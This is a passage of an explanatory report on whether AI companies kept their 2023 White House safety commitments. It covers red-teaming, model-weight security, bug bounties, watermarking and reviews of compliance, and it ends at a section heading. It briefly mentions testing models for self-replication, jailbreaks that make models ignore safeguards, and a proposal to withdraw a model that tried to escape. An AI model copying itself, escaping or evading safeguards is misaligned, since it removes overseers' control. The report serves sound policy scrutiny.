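# Did AI companies keep their 2023 White House commitments? The assessments and their evidence

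## What the companies promised the White House

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight pledges on the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence. Sixteen companies made them to President Joe Biden's administration in 2023 and 2024. The pledges mainly concern generative models, which produce text, images, sound or computer code. The United States had no law written specifically for AI at the time, and Biden's officials presented the pledges as a "bridge to government action" while they prepared an executive order and asked Congress for legislation.

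Seven companies signed the commitments on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed alone in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product.

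The companies all made the same eight pledges, though their businesses are very different. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build some of the most capable general models in the world, while Nvidia is best known for chips and Scale AI for preparing the data other firms use to train their models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later objected that some pledges fit some signatories badly, such as when a company that mostly does not develop models promises to guard them.

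### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full July text, and its *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains the September text. Both versions have the same eight headings. Commitments 1 and 2 come under safety, 3 and 4 under security, and the other four under trust. The September version adds some qualifiers and changes the scope clause, which limits pledges about particular models to models more powerful than a stated benchmark.

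Commitment 1 is about red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm, much as an attacker or a malicious user would. Companies promised to develop a detailed red-teaming regime for all major public releases of new models within scope, and to draw on independent experts as well as their own staff. They also agreed on what the testers should look for:

- whether a model makes it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
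- whether it can help someone find and exploit weaknesses in software;
- what it can do once connected to other systems and tools, including the control of physical equipment;
- whether it can copy itself;
- whether it causes societal harms such as bias and discrimination.

Besides testing, the companies promised to research interpretability (working out how a system reaches its decisions) and ways to make systems harder to misuse. They did not agree on a common set of tests, as the law firm WilmerHale pointed out that week in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Two companies could therefore each red-team a model for biological risk and produce results that nobody could compare.

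In the heading of commitment 2, the companies promise to work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The text below it specifically requires them only to establish or join a forum where they develop and adopt shared safety standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It describes sharing information about new risks only as something the forum "can facilitate". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded such a forum, the Frontier Model Forum, in the same month as the first signing, and Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024.

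Commitment 3 covers model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property by limiting access to people whose jobs require it, keeping and using the weights in a suitably secure environment, and running a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee trying to steal the weights. The programme has to match the protection that the company gives its most valuable trade secrets. The commitment still allows companies to publish weights on purpose, as Meta did with its Llama models.

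Under commitment 4, companies agreed to reward outsiders for finding flaws. The usual method is a bug bounty, which pays people who report a weakness to the company rather than exploit it. Software firms ran bug bounties long before generative AI. A signatory can set up a new bounty, contest or prize for systems within scope, or add its AI systems to an existing bounty programme. The commitment gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of a weakness, so it covers what a model does when prompted as well as ordinary security holes.

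Commitment 5 covers ways to identify AI-generated content. Companies may use watermarks, provenance data, or both. A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself that software can detect. Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how the content was made and with what tool. Google's SynthID tool watermarks what its Gemini models generate, while Microsoft attaches provenance data to images from the DALL-E 3 model (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model that created the content but need not identify the user. Companies also promised to provide tools for checking whether content came from their systems, and to work with other firms and standards bodies on a technical framework.

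The commitment covers only audio and visual content, and it excludes content that people can readily recognise as artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. Readers of the White House's July fact sheet could easily miss the restriction to audio and visual content, because its summary refers to letting users know "when content is AI generated" without limiting the kind of content. An unmarked chatbot essay would therefore fall short of the summary without breaching the commitment.

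In commitment 6, companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public model release within scope. Each report must cover the safety evaluations the company ran, the limitations that bear on appropriate use, the model's possible effects on fairness, bias and other social concerns, and how the model held up when testers attacked it. Companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Most developers call such a document a model card or a system card. Miller quotes Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, describing it as a report that shows the testing a company has done and how the system performs on a range of tasks. The companies did not settle how detailed a report must be.

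The last two commitments are much looser. In commitment 7, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing the risks of AI. It sets no minimum spending, staffing or output for any of these. In commitment 8, companies agree to support AI research and development on problems such as climate change, the early detection of cancer and cyber threats. They also agree to back training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand what the technology can and cannot do. Almost any large technology company could probably point to something it does that fits commitment 8.

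### No monitor, no deadline, no penalty

Neither version of the text names anyone to monitor the companies. On the day of the first signing, O'Brien and Miller (2023) wrote in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some of the pledges called for outside oversight without details of who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. In an interview reported in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), White House chief of staff Jeff Zients promised to "use every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the pledges, and added that legislation was necessary. Wang and colleagues regard the lack of a monitor as a key design flaw in the commitments.

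The commitments also have no timetable. The companies made them "immediately", and the text sets no later date for carrying them out. This matters little for a bug bounty, since outsiders can see whether one exists, but it matters a good deal for watermarking. The duty to mark content applies to systems introduced after a company has developed its watermarking system, so a company could spend five years developing one without missing a deadline.

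The law firm WilmerHale found no enforcement mechanism in the commitments, though it still considered them the administration's most serious step so far towards regulating AI. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argues that the Federal Trade Commission can enforce them under existing law. The commission polices deceptive business practices, and a company that makes a public promise and breaks it may be deceiving its customers. The commission would still have to show that a company broke its promise, which is difficult where the wording is as loose as in commitment 7.

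A more recent voluntary pledge includes independent audits and deadlines, which the 2023 commitments lacked. President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to it in September 2026. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Five of the six had also signed in 2023. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. They may not meet those dates.

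### Whether the promises still stand

The companies said they intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. They did not say whose regulations would count, or who would decide whether the issues were substantially the same.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the commitments. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not affect the companies' own promises. In March 2025, the watchdog group the Midas Project reported that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

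Since then states have begun to legislate. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments describes a framework the company wrote to comply with SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models. The page links the company's testing and public reports to later voluntary codes, including the G7's code of conduct and the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, rather than to the 2023 White House pledges. A company might argue that a law like California's has replaced some of the White House commitments, but it would be a stretch to say that it ends all eight. A state law on advanced models doesn't replace pledges on cancer research or worker training, and Duball describes a federal government that is staying with self-regulation. The promises therefore appear to be still in force, even if the companies seldom mention them.

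### Checking the promises from outside

There was no official monitor, so journalists and academics did the checking. Three assessments matter most. For a first-anniversary article in *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven companies in the first group what they had done about each commitment, and presented the six replies she received alongside comments from outside researchers. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also from the first anniversary, compared the companies' practices with the wording of the pledges, largely through interviews with independent critics. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, or "indicators", and scored all sixteen companies on what each had published by the end of 2024.

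All three had to decide what counts as keeping a pledge. Suppose a company invites two outside biologists to probe a new model for an afternoon. It has drawn on independent experts, as commitment 1 requires, but a strict reader would still say that one afternoon of testing is not a "regime". Most of the signatories will pass if an assessor asks whether they did anything under each heading, but many will fail on the same facts if the assessor asks whether they did enough to serve the purpose of the pledge.

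Commitment 6 is the only one that asks for regular public reports, and commitment 1 adds that companies will disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in them. A company can fulfill the other six without publishing anything about what it did. It may have good reason not to publish details of how it protects model weights, because they would help an attacker. An assessor who relies on published documents will then mark down a careful but secretive company. Asking the companies directly can provide the missing information, but the assessor must take their word for things that no outsider can inspect.

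Proof that a company does what it promised does not show that it does so because of the promise. WilmerHale observed in July 2023 that many AI companies were already red-teaming their models, and commitment 4 expressly allows companies to use their existing bug bounty programmes. To credit the White House with a practice, an assessor needs some idea of what the company would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could have provided some of this information by publishing a report six months after signing on what they had done about each commitment, although the 2023 text did not include such a request.

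## The case that the promises were largely kept

By the end of 2024, the first seven signatories could together name at least one action they had taken under each of the eight headings. Several companies had also published progress reports, and Biden's officials said they were happy with the progress. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves or from the government that obtained the pledges, but it still deserves serious consideration because much of it is specific enough for an outsider to check.

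The broadest collection of company updates is Miller's survey for MLex, a news service that covers regulation. It covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of November 2024. All six said they ran internal and external tests on their latest systems before release. OpenAI described a "preparedness" team that looks for ways someone could misuse a model in a cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear attack. Anthropic and OpenAI said they also tested new models with the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. For example, the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch and shared its results with the American one.

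The companies also gave examples for the other pledges. Amazon helped host a workshop on how AI might add to biological risks, and it watermarked every image from its Titan generator by default. Microsoft published its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* in May 2024. Meta gave developers standalone safety tools, including a set of tests for cybersecurity risk. For commitment 8, Microsoft cited satellite maps of people vulnerable to climate change, and Anthropic said that Pfizer and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute were using Claude in cancer work.

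Inflection gave no such details. Its chief executive, Sean White, said only that the company was continuing to work on pre-release safety evaluation, "internal and external red-teaming" and research on societal risk.

### The administration's verdict

The administration's praise was warm but mostly general. When Apple signed in July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser, was more specific at a Washington event that September. Miller quotes him as saying that publishing a model card with each major new system was one of the things companies had committed to "and have lived up to". He also called the agreements a much-needed source of information about the industry.

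Buchanan was talking about only one of the eight pledges, and probably the easiest to verify, since anyone can see whether a company has published a model card. But a published card may leave out required content, and Wang and colleagues did not give OpenAI, their highest scorer, the points for reporting a model's limitations and appropriate uses. Buchanan was also not a neutral judge, because he worked for the president who had secured the pledges.

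The administration thought well enough of voluntary pledges to ask for more. In September 2024, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a separate set of commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which includes fake nude images of real people. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published the following month, listed that agreement among the year's achievements, though it was too early to know whether the companies would keep their promises.

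### The companies' own progress reports

In autumn 2023, Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* claimed "significant progress" on pledges that were only months old. Microsoft and Meta also produced documents that year, but for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, and OpenAI published a general safety update in 2024. Wang and colleagues include all of these among the materials in which companies discuss their conduct in relation to the commitments, though the Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI documents were not primarily replies to the White House.

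Amazon's *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024) came out shortly before the first anniversary of the commitments. Amazon said it had developed over 70 internal and external offerings, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an offering. The update also covered red-teaming, watermarks, work with governments and researchers, and support for education.

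Salesforce went further in September 2024 with a white paper that addresses each of the eight commitments in turn. According to the company's summary of the paper, Salesforce had run 19 internal and two external red-team exercises, and it credited the testing with a 35% cut in toxic, biased or unsafe outputs from one marketing feature.

Some other entries in that summary don't address the pledge they are listed under. Under the commitment on watermarks and provenance, Salesforce describes more than 350 ethics reviews of its products but doesn't mention watermarks or provenance data. Under the commitment on public reporting, it says it publishes model cards for a number of its predictive models, but the pledge covers generative ones. A reader who saw only that all eight headings had text under them would get too favorable an impression.

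The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tried to get comparable answers. In December 2024 it wrote to signatories of the White House commitments and of a separate accord on AI in elections, asking what they had done and suggesting that they answer by numbered commitment. The replies varied a great deal:

- Google went through all eight, with several examples for each. For commitment 1 it cited its continuing tests of frontier models and a new $10 million fund for outside safety research.
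- Amazon's reply, from Schrantz (2025), was organised by theme. It covered red-teaming, industry bodies and invisible watermarks, and it discussed the encryption of customers' data but not the protection of Amazon's own model weights.
- Microsoft wrote at length about the election accord and did not address the White House commitments.
- Palantir answered all eight while pointing out that it does not focus on building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most of the pledges are about. Its bug bounty dates from 2019, four years before it signed.
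- Inflection, which had given MLex one general sentence, now answered each commitment in turn.

Google gave the fullest answers, but they too strayed from the commitments' wording. As evidence of information sharing under commitment 2, Google told the Brennan Center that it had signed the 2024 Seoul safety commitments, contributed to a national research computing project and helped launch a contest to find blind spots in image generators. These may all be worthwhile, but signing new commitments is weak evidence that Google kept its earlier ones. For commitment 3, Google described its security framework and a new industry coalition but did not mention an insider-threat programme, which the pledge specifically requires.

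Inflection's reply is the most candid and the most confusing. The company admitted that it did "not yet have a formal watermarking system in place" and said it planned to provide regular public reports. It also said it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in evaluating its models. Two months earlier, its chief executive had told MLex that the company was continuing to work on external red-teaming. Both statements could be true if the work was at an early stage, but someone who had read only the statement to MLex would have assumed that outside experts were already testing the models.

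### Anthropic's tracking page

Anthropic instead put its commitments on a page that it updates. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* counted 72 promises on the page, made over 16 months. Wang and colleagues singled out the page as a promising practice because it listed all of Anthropic's commitments and matched them to what the company had done. They said every major AI company could do something similar. By late 2024 Anthropic had signed up to several codes with similar requirements, such as outside testing, and the page let readers see how one activity served several promises. The researchers added that their praise did not mean Anthropic had met their standard for each pledge.

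The matching is less helpful for the White House commitments than the praise suggests. An Anthropic archive copy is dated 19 November 2024, but at least part of the text is newer, because it describes a research project the company launched in February 2025. The copy includes the 2023 White House commitments in a list of eight agreements at the end, but under each topic it names only other agreements, as the July 2026 edition does. Readers who wanted to know how Anthropic had kept a particular promise would have to do the matching themselves, though an earlier version may have been clearer.

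The page also understates the company's work in at least one place. In the archived copy, the heading "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" closely follows the wording of commitment 3, but none of the six items under it describes a programme for catching insiders. Wang and colleagues found evidence of such a programme in Anthropic's security standard and credited no other signatory with one. In the Anthropic edition of July 2026, the heading has become "Cybersecurity Safeguards".

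The White House commitments disappeared from a page on Anthropic's website in early 2025. The Midas Project said the deleted material included promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic left up its commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which also came from Biden's White House. According to People of Color in Tech, Anthropic's Jack Clark said the removal was unintentional and the company was working on a fix. "This isn't a change in substance", he wrote.

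Clark's explanation is plausible. The archived copy, which contains text from February 2025 or later, does list the commitments, so it may show the page after the repair. His reply was also firmer than what Anthropic had said a few months before. After Donald Trump's election victory, reporters for FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stick to the pledges. Inflection, Nvidia and Scale AI indicated that they would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Still, the episode exposed a weakness in tracking pages, because the company that made the promises also controls the record of them. In this case, it took an outside group to notice the change.

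### Two disputed claims

Wang and colleagues compared the companies' statements with the text of the pledges and sometimes disagreed with the companies. They give one example from Meta and one from Salesforce.

Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers had already credited that material under public reporting, and for information sharing they wanted to see something beyond what Meta had made public.

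Meta's reading has some merit, since a public document also reaches other companies and governments. But commitment 2 specifically mentions attempts to get around safeguards. A company that discovers a reliable way to make chatbots explain how to build a weapon should warn its competitors, but doing so in a blog post would be reckless. If publication counts, a company can keep the pledge without ever sharing the information that most needs a private channel. Citing its membership of the Frontier Model Forum would have been a better answer for Meta. Salesforce also counted publication, listing more than 20 public articles under the same commitment.

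The dispute over Salesforce is about its bug bounty programme, in which the company said it had invested more than $18.9 million. Salesforce said the programme helped prevent cybersecurity threats "across our technology offerings". Wang and colleagues withheld the point because the company had not specified that the programme covered AI systems, as commitment 4 requires.

Salesforce's case is closer. It sells AI products, and "technology offerings" could easily include them, in which case it lost the point because of vague wording. But the size of the bounty doesn't help settle this, because a company could spend $18.9 million on flaws in ordinary software and nothing on flaws in models. One sentence about scope would have been enough, such as Inflection's statement to the Brennan Center that its programme "explicitly includes AI-related features and services".

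### What a company's own account can establish

A company's report that something exists is good evidence when outsiders can check it. Anyone can read Microsoft's transparency report, and the British institute could contradict Anthropic's claim that the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet if it were false. Admissions are also credible. Inflection, for example, had nothing to gain by telling the Brennan Center that it lacked a watermarking system. A company's reply can also fill a gap in the public documents. Wang and colleagues gave Inflection a zero for protecting model weights, but in January 2025 Inflection said that it encrypted its weights and let only staff with additional background checks handle them. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, but it is more informative than the zero.

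It is much harder to learn from a company's progress report how well it did something. Salesforce's total of 21 red-team exercises means little unless readers know how thorough they were and how many models went untested. The 35% improvement comes from one feature that the company chose to mention. Companies also have no reason to volunteer what they have stopped doing. While Meta was describing its safety tools and research to MLex, David Evan Harris, who had worked on its Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams, told a Senate committee that "those teams do not exist" any more. Miller also reports that William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified that AI companies were putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. Former employees may have grievances, and Meta could have moved the work elsewhere, but none of this would have appeared in a progress report.

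An independent audit could fill some of these gaps, but Miller noted that the word "audit" was "conspicuously absent" from every update the companies gave. This breaks no promise, since the commitments do not require an audit. The safety institutes' tests are the closest thing to one, but they examined models before release and did not assess whether a company had kept its eight pledges. Inflection mentioned "independent audits" in its January 2025 reply but did not say who had carried them out or what they had covered.

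IBM, one of the signatories, told FedScoop that it wanted American rules without burdens "such as mandatory third-party audits". Anthropic had moved some way toward outside scrutiny by July 2026. It says on its voluntary commitments page that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity and that its reports on model risks are subject to outside review. It also requires vendors that handle its data to undergo independent security audits.

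## The first-anniversary reviews and their mixed verdicts

Two outside reviews of the commitments came out in July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed. *MIT Technology Review* graded all eight commitments and was fairly complimentary about the companies' technical work, but less so about their openness. Transformer, a newsletter about AI and its politics, called the companies' record "patchy". The reviews covered much the same conduct, so they disagree mainly about how much a company must do to keep a promise. Some of the details have changed since mid-2024.

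### Eight grades from *MIT Technology Review*

The magazine published Heikkilä's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) on 22 July. The grades are based on replies from all of the first seven signatories except Inflection. Three researchers from outside the companies also gave their views: Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan who works on AI and democracy; Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University; and Brandie Nonnecke, who directed the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley.

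Each commitment received one grade, which covered all the companies together.

| Commitment | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Good | Companies reported testing by their own staff and by outsiders |
| 2. Information sharing | More work needed | Companies had joined shared forums but showed less progress on sharing itself |
| 3. Model weight security | Good | Companies reported work on cybersecurity and insider threats |
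| 4. Outside reporting of flaws | More work needed | Outsiders still lacked good enough ways to report problems |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | Good | Companies had developed tools for marking AI-made content |
| 6. Public reporting | More work needed | Companies disclosed too little about their systems |
| 7. Societal-risk research | Very good | Companies had invested in safety research |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Very good | Companies could point to AI projects in science, health and climate |

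The three commitments with the lowest grade require a company to give something to people it doesn't control. It has to share warnings with rivals and governments, reward outsiders for finding its mistakes, or tell the public what its models can't do. A company can do most of the work for the other five in-house. Even in external red-teaming, it normally chooses the testers and decides what they see. Overall, the review therefore found technical progress without matching accountability. Wang and colleagues summarise the review in much the same way.

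Commitments 7 and 8 received the two top grades, but they are also the loosest of the eight. A company that pays for some safety research and helps with a few medical projects has probably done what it promised. The "very good" grades therefore don't show that the companies worked harder on research than on red-teaming, because the research commitments may have required less of them.

The "good" verdict for commitment 3 is harder to assess. FedScoop, which summarised the review later that year, listed insider-threat safeguards among the areas where the magazine had found progress. Yet Wang and colleagues found an insider-threat programme in public documents for only one of the six companies that replied, Anthropic. The other five may have had undisclosed programmes, but a journalist asking how a company guards its model weights has little evidence beyond the company's own answer.

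### What the three researchers thought

Hickok was the harshest of the three. *Hickok*, a notice on the University of Michigan's website (Hindi, 2024), quotes her as seeing "some good practices towards their own products" from companies that were otherwise "nowhere near where we need them to be". The second half of that remark concerns good governance and "protection of rights at large", a much wider test than the eight commitments set, and a company could keep all eight and still fall short of it. Her comment is better read as an argument for regulation, which she also called for, than as a finding that companies had broken their commitments.

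Nonnecke described the companies as "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated", according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies' self-regulation*. She thought people should ask whether the companies' checks on themselves were rigorous. She still thought the United States should hold companies to the pledges while it had no comprehensive federal law.

Her caution carries some extra weight because she initially supported the commitments. Ten days after the first signing, in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) acknowledged that it was easy to call them too weak, too vague and too late, but defended them. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute later told FedScoop that the pledges were broad and not "game-changing commitments".

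Bommasani questioned whether the commitments had caused the good practices. He later co-wrote the 2025 scoring study with Wang, and its acknowledgements thank Heikkilä for discussions. These links don't discredit either piece of work, but they mean the two are not fully independent confirmations of the same result.

### Keeping the letter of the promise

Transformer relied mainly on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work on the site AI Lab Watch. He said that companies had repeatedly failed to meet commitments, but also that most companies were "technically meeting" most of their commitments, though often weakly.

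The evidence for outright failure was thin. Stein-Perlman pointed to an OpenAI bug bounty that excluded problems with its models, and to Microsoft and Meta's apparent lack of tests for whether a model can copy itself. Meta answered that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, a possible precursor. That defence is reasonable given the commitment's wording, since companies promised to give self-replication "significant attention" in designing their tests, not to run a particular one. However, testing for a possible precursor does not directly show whether a model can copy itself.

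His other, stronger claim is that the commitments are so vague that a company can satisfy them by doing very little, so outsiders learn very little about safety from its compliance. His main example was bug bounties. Google, Microsoft and Meta all ran programmes that met the pledge on paper but excluded important safety problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He thought that even a bounty with many such gaps "arguably complies".

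If he is right about that, though, his complaint about OpenAI is weaker. A bounty that covers security holes in an AI product but not the model's outputs could also arguably comply, because commitment 4 lets a company add its AI systems to an existing programme. Transformer listed OpenAI's bounty as a failure and then quoted an argument that might excuse it. A more consistent reading is that OpenAI had narrowly met a weak commitment. The company has since opened a separate programme for safety problems, described in OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, but it still excludes jailbreaks.

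Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, made a different complaint to Transformer. He said companies had put together the "trappings" of responsible development "without a lot of the follow-through". His main evidence was that companies said they had done comprehensive red-teaming, but the public did not know the results or exactly what the testers had been looking for.

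In *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies*, EPIC argued in July 2023 that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules. Fergusson's scepticism a year later was consistent with that position. His point about missing results should still be judged on its own merits, and it has some later support. Wang and colleagues credited only three of the six companies that answered Heikkilä (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) with reporting on their adversarial testing by the end of 2024.

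Several people Transformer spoke to were less negative. They called the commitments a good first step, because companies could act on them faster than Congress could pass a law and policymakers could watch early versions of possible rules in use. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did not think voluntary testing could be enough indefinitely and expected the world to eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

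### AI Lab Watch's list of promises

Stein-Perlman also kept a page on AI Lab Watch that tracked companies' commitments on safety and extreme risks, and asked readers to tell him about any he had missed. He did not connect the page to the site's scorecard, which rates the companies. That separation fits the argument he made to Transformer that promises are worth recording but companies should be rated on what they do.

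He did think promises could be useful. In his post announcing the page, he argued that a company with a good safety practice should announce it and, where relevant, show that it is following through. Doing so makes the company more likely to continue the practice, lets it take credit, and can lead competitors to copy it. For measures that would be costly and ineffective if only one company took them, he suggested that a company promise to act if it had assurance that every other leading developer would too.

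The post also listed useful promises that no company had made at the time, including to withdraw a model that had demonstrably tried to escape, to protect whistleblowers, and to do anything concrete about external auditors. None of these is among the eight White House commitments, so a company could have kept all eight without doing any of them. Companies began to address external auditing only recently, with the accord of September 2026.

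Later, Stein-Perlman started a second page, on incidents in which AI companies had lied, broken promises or acted shadily. In AI Lab Watch's *New page integrity*, he explained that he had given up on including overall comparisons between the companies because he had little confidence in his high-level judgments. He also warned readers against judging a company by the length of its section, since OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents partly because they talked more about safety and made more promises. He knew of none at Elon Musk's xAI, apart from Musk's personal affairs, and attributed this to the company never talking about safety.

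FedScoop noted that xAI was never publicly identified as a signatory, so no anniversary review could find that it had broken a commitment. Counting only broken promises would therefore rank xAI above companies that made many commitments and kept most of them. Stein-Perlman's caution also applies to his own remark that "most" companies met "most" commitments. Transformer published no count of companies or commitments with the remark, so it is best read as the impression of someone who followed the subject closely.

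### Effort and substance

The magazine mostly gave credit for effort, and tended to give good grades wherever companies could describe serious activity. Transformer's critics wanted to know whether the activity achieved anything. The two approaches differ most clearly on red-teaming, which the magazine rated "good" and Fergusson regarded as largely unverifiable.

Both judgments can be right, because the duty to report test results comes mainly under commitment 6. The magazine gave that commitment a low grade, so it penalised secrecy there. Fergusson went further and saw no reason to trust the claim that the testing was comprehensive if nobody outside could see the results.

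Three critics with different standards were all dissatisfied with the companies' bug bounties. The magazine wanted more work, and Stein-Perlman thought the bounties were poor but probably complied with commitment 4. Only the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group writing at around the same time, said that few signatories had lived up to that commitment.

The federation also complained that companies tested their models before release but did too little testing as the products changed. This may be an important safety gap, but commitment 1 covers "major public releases of new models" and doesn't clearly require tests after each update. As this example shows, the main difficulty with judging by substance is that a critic can always think of something more that a responsible company would do. The critic then ends up judging the company against promises it should have made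 but didn't.

Judging by effort has the opposite fault, because it favours pledges that require little. It can also overlook the standards of quality in the commitments, which call for a "robust" insider-threat programme and a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" red-teaming regime. A company that ran a token exercise would have made an effort without doing what it promised. So an assessor has to consider quality to some extent even when the only question is whether a company kept its word. Stein-Perlman's distinction between complying and complying well is more useful here than a verdict of "good" or "falling short", provided that assessors apply it to one commitment at a time.

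### How much weight the reviews can bear

Neither review published criteria for its judgments. Heikkilä's readers could not tell what would have raised commitment 2 from "more work needed" to "good", or why commitment 7 deserved a higher grade than commitment 1. Grading the companies as a group also hid large differences between them. The magazine gave the whole group a "good" on red-teaming, whereas Wang and colleagues later gave Anthropic and OpenAI all three available points and Amazon and Microsoft one each.

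Wang and colleagues say their results "largely agree" with Heikkilä's, but the agreement is weaker when the comparison is limited to the six companies that replied to her. In the 2025 study, those companies average 83% on information sharing, 81% on public reporting and 75% on outside reporting of flaws, the three commitments on which Heikkilä wanted more work. They average only 44% on model weight security, which she called good, and 50% on addressing society's greatest challenges, which she called very good.

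Part of the gap comes from the evidence, since a company may describe security measures to a journalist that it hasn't documented anywhere. The rest comes from what each assessor required for credit. For instance, the study gave every signatory a point on information sharing for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but gave none of them the point for helping citizens understand the technology. These choices affect the results so much that it is hard to tell from the two rankings which pledges the companies neglected most.

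A more obvious limit is that the magazine relied on company replies. The companies chose which examples to give, and Wang and colleagues describe the answers as brief. Outside comments from Hickok, Bommasani and Nonnecke helped because they had no reason to flatter the companies, but they, like the magazine, could not inspect a company's security or read its unpublished test results.

Transformer's review has a different weakness, its narrow coverage. It discussed testing and bug bounties in some detail and criticized transparency in general, but had nothing specific on watermarks (commitment 5), model weights, or the use of AI for medicine and climate. Its headline about companies falling short on "their promises" therefore rests on perhaps three of the eight commitments. The magazine's review covered all eight.

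The article's choice of evidence was also somewhat one-sided. It cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o, but left out a second employee's denial of negligence and OpenAI's promise to allow more time for tests. Transformer had reported both in its weekly edition nine days before the anniversary. The author disclosed that their partner worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies under discussion, but still criticised Google's bug bounty.

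Both reviews also left out the eight companies in the second group, which had signed ten months earlier. The omission matters most for watermarking, because Adobe and Stability AI both make image generators. Apple's omission is different because the White House announced its signature only on 26 July 2024, four days after the magazine's article appeared. FedScoop contacted all sixteen signatories that autumn, but asked only whether they would keep the pledges in future.

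## The 2025 study that scored sixteen companies

Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford scored all sixteen signatories in the most detailed assessment of the commitments. They gave OpenAI the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average score was slightly above 50%.

A company earned a point for an action only if the researchers found something the company had published showing it had taken that action. A score of 53% therefore doesn't mean that a company broke 47% of its promises.

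The approach comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani, Klyman and others started in 2023. It scores AI developers on 100 indicators of openness about subjects such as training data, model risks and how people use the models. Published documents are the right evidence for measuring openness, but they are less direct evidence of whether a company has kept its promises on security or testing.

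Some evidence suggests that scoring companies helps campaigners. Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kogen, who interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups about that index and found that it gave social movements clear, newsworthy information. This does not necessarily mean that companies behave better because of the scores.

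### Thirty yes-or-no questions

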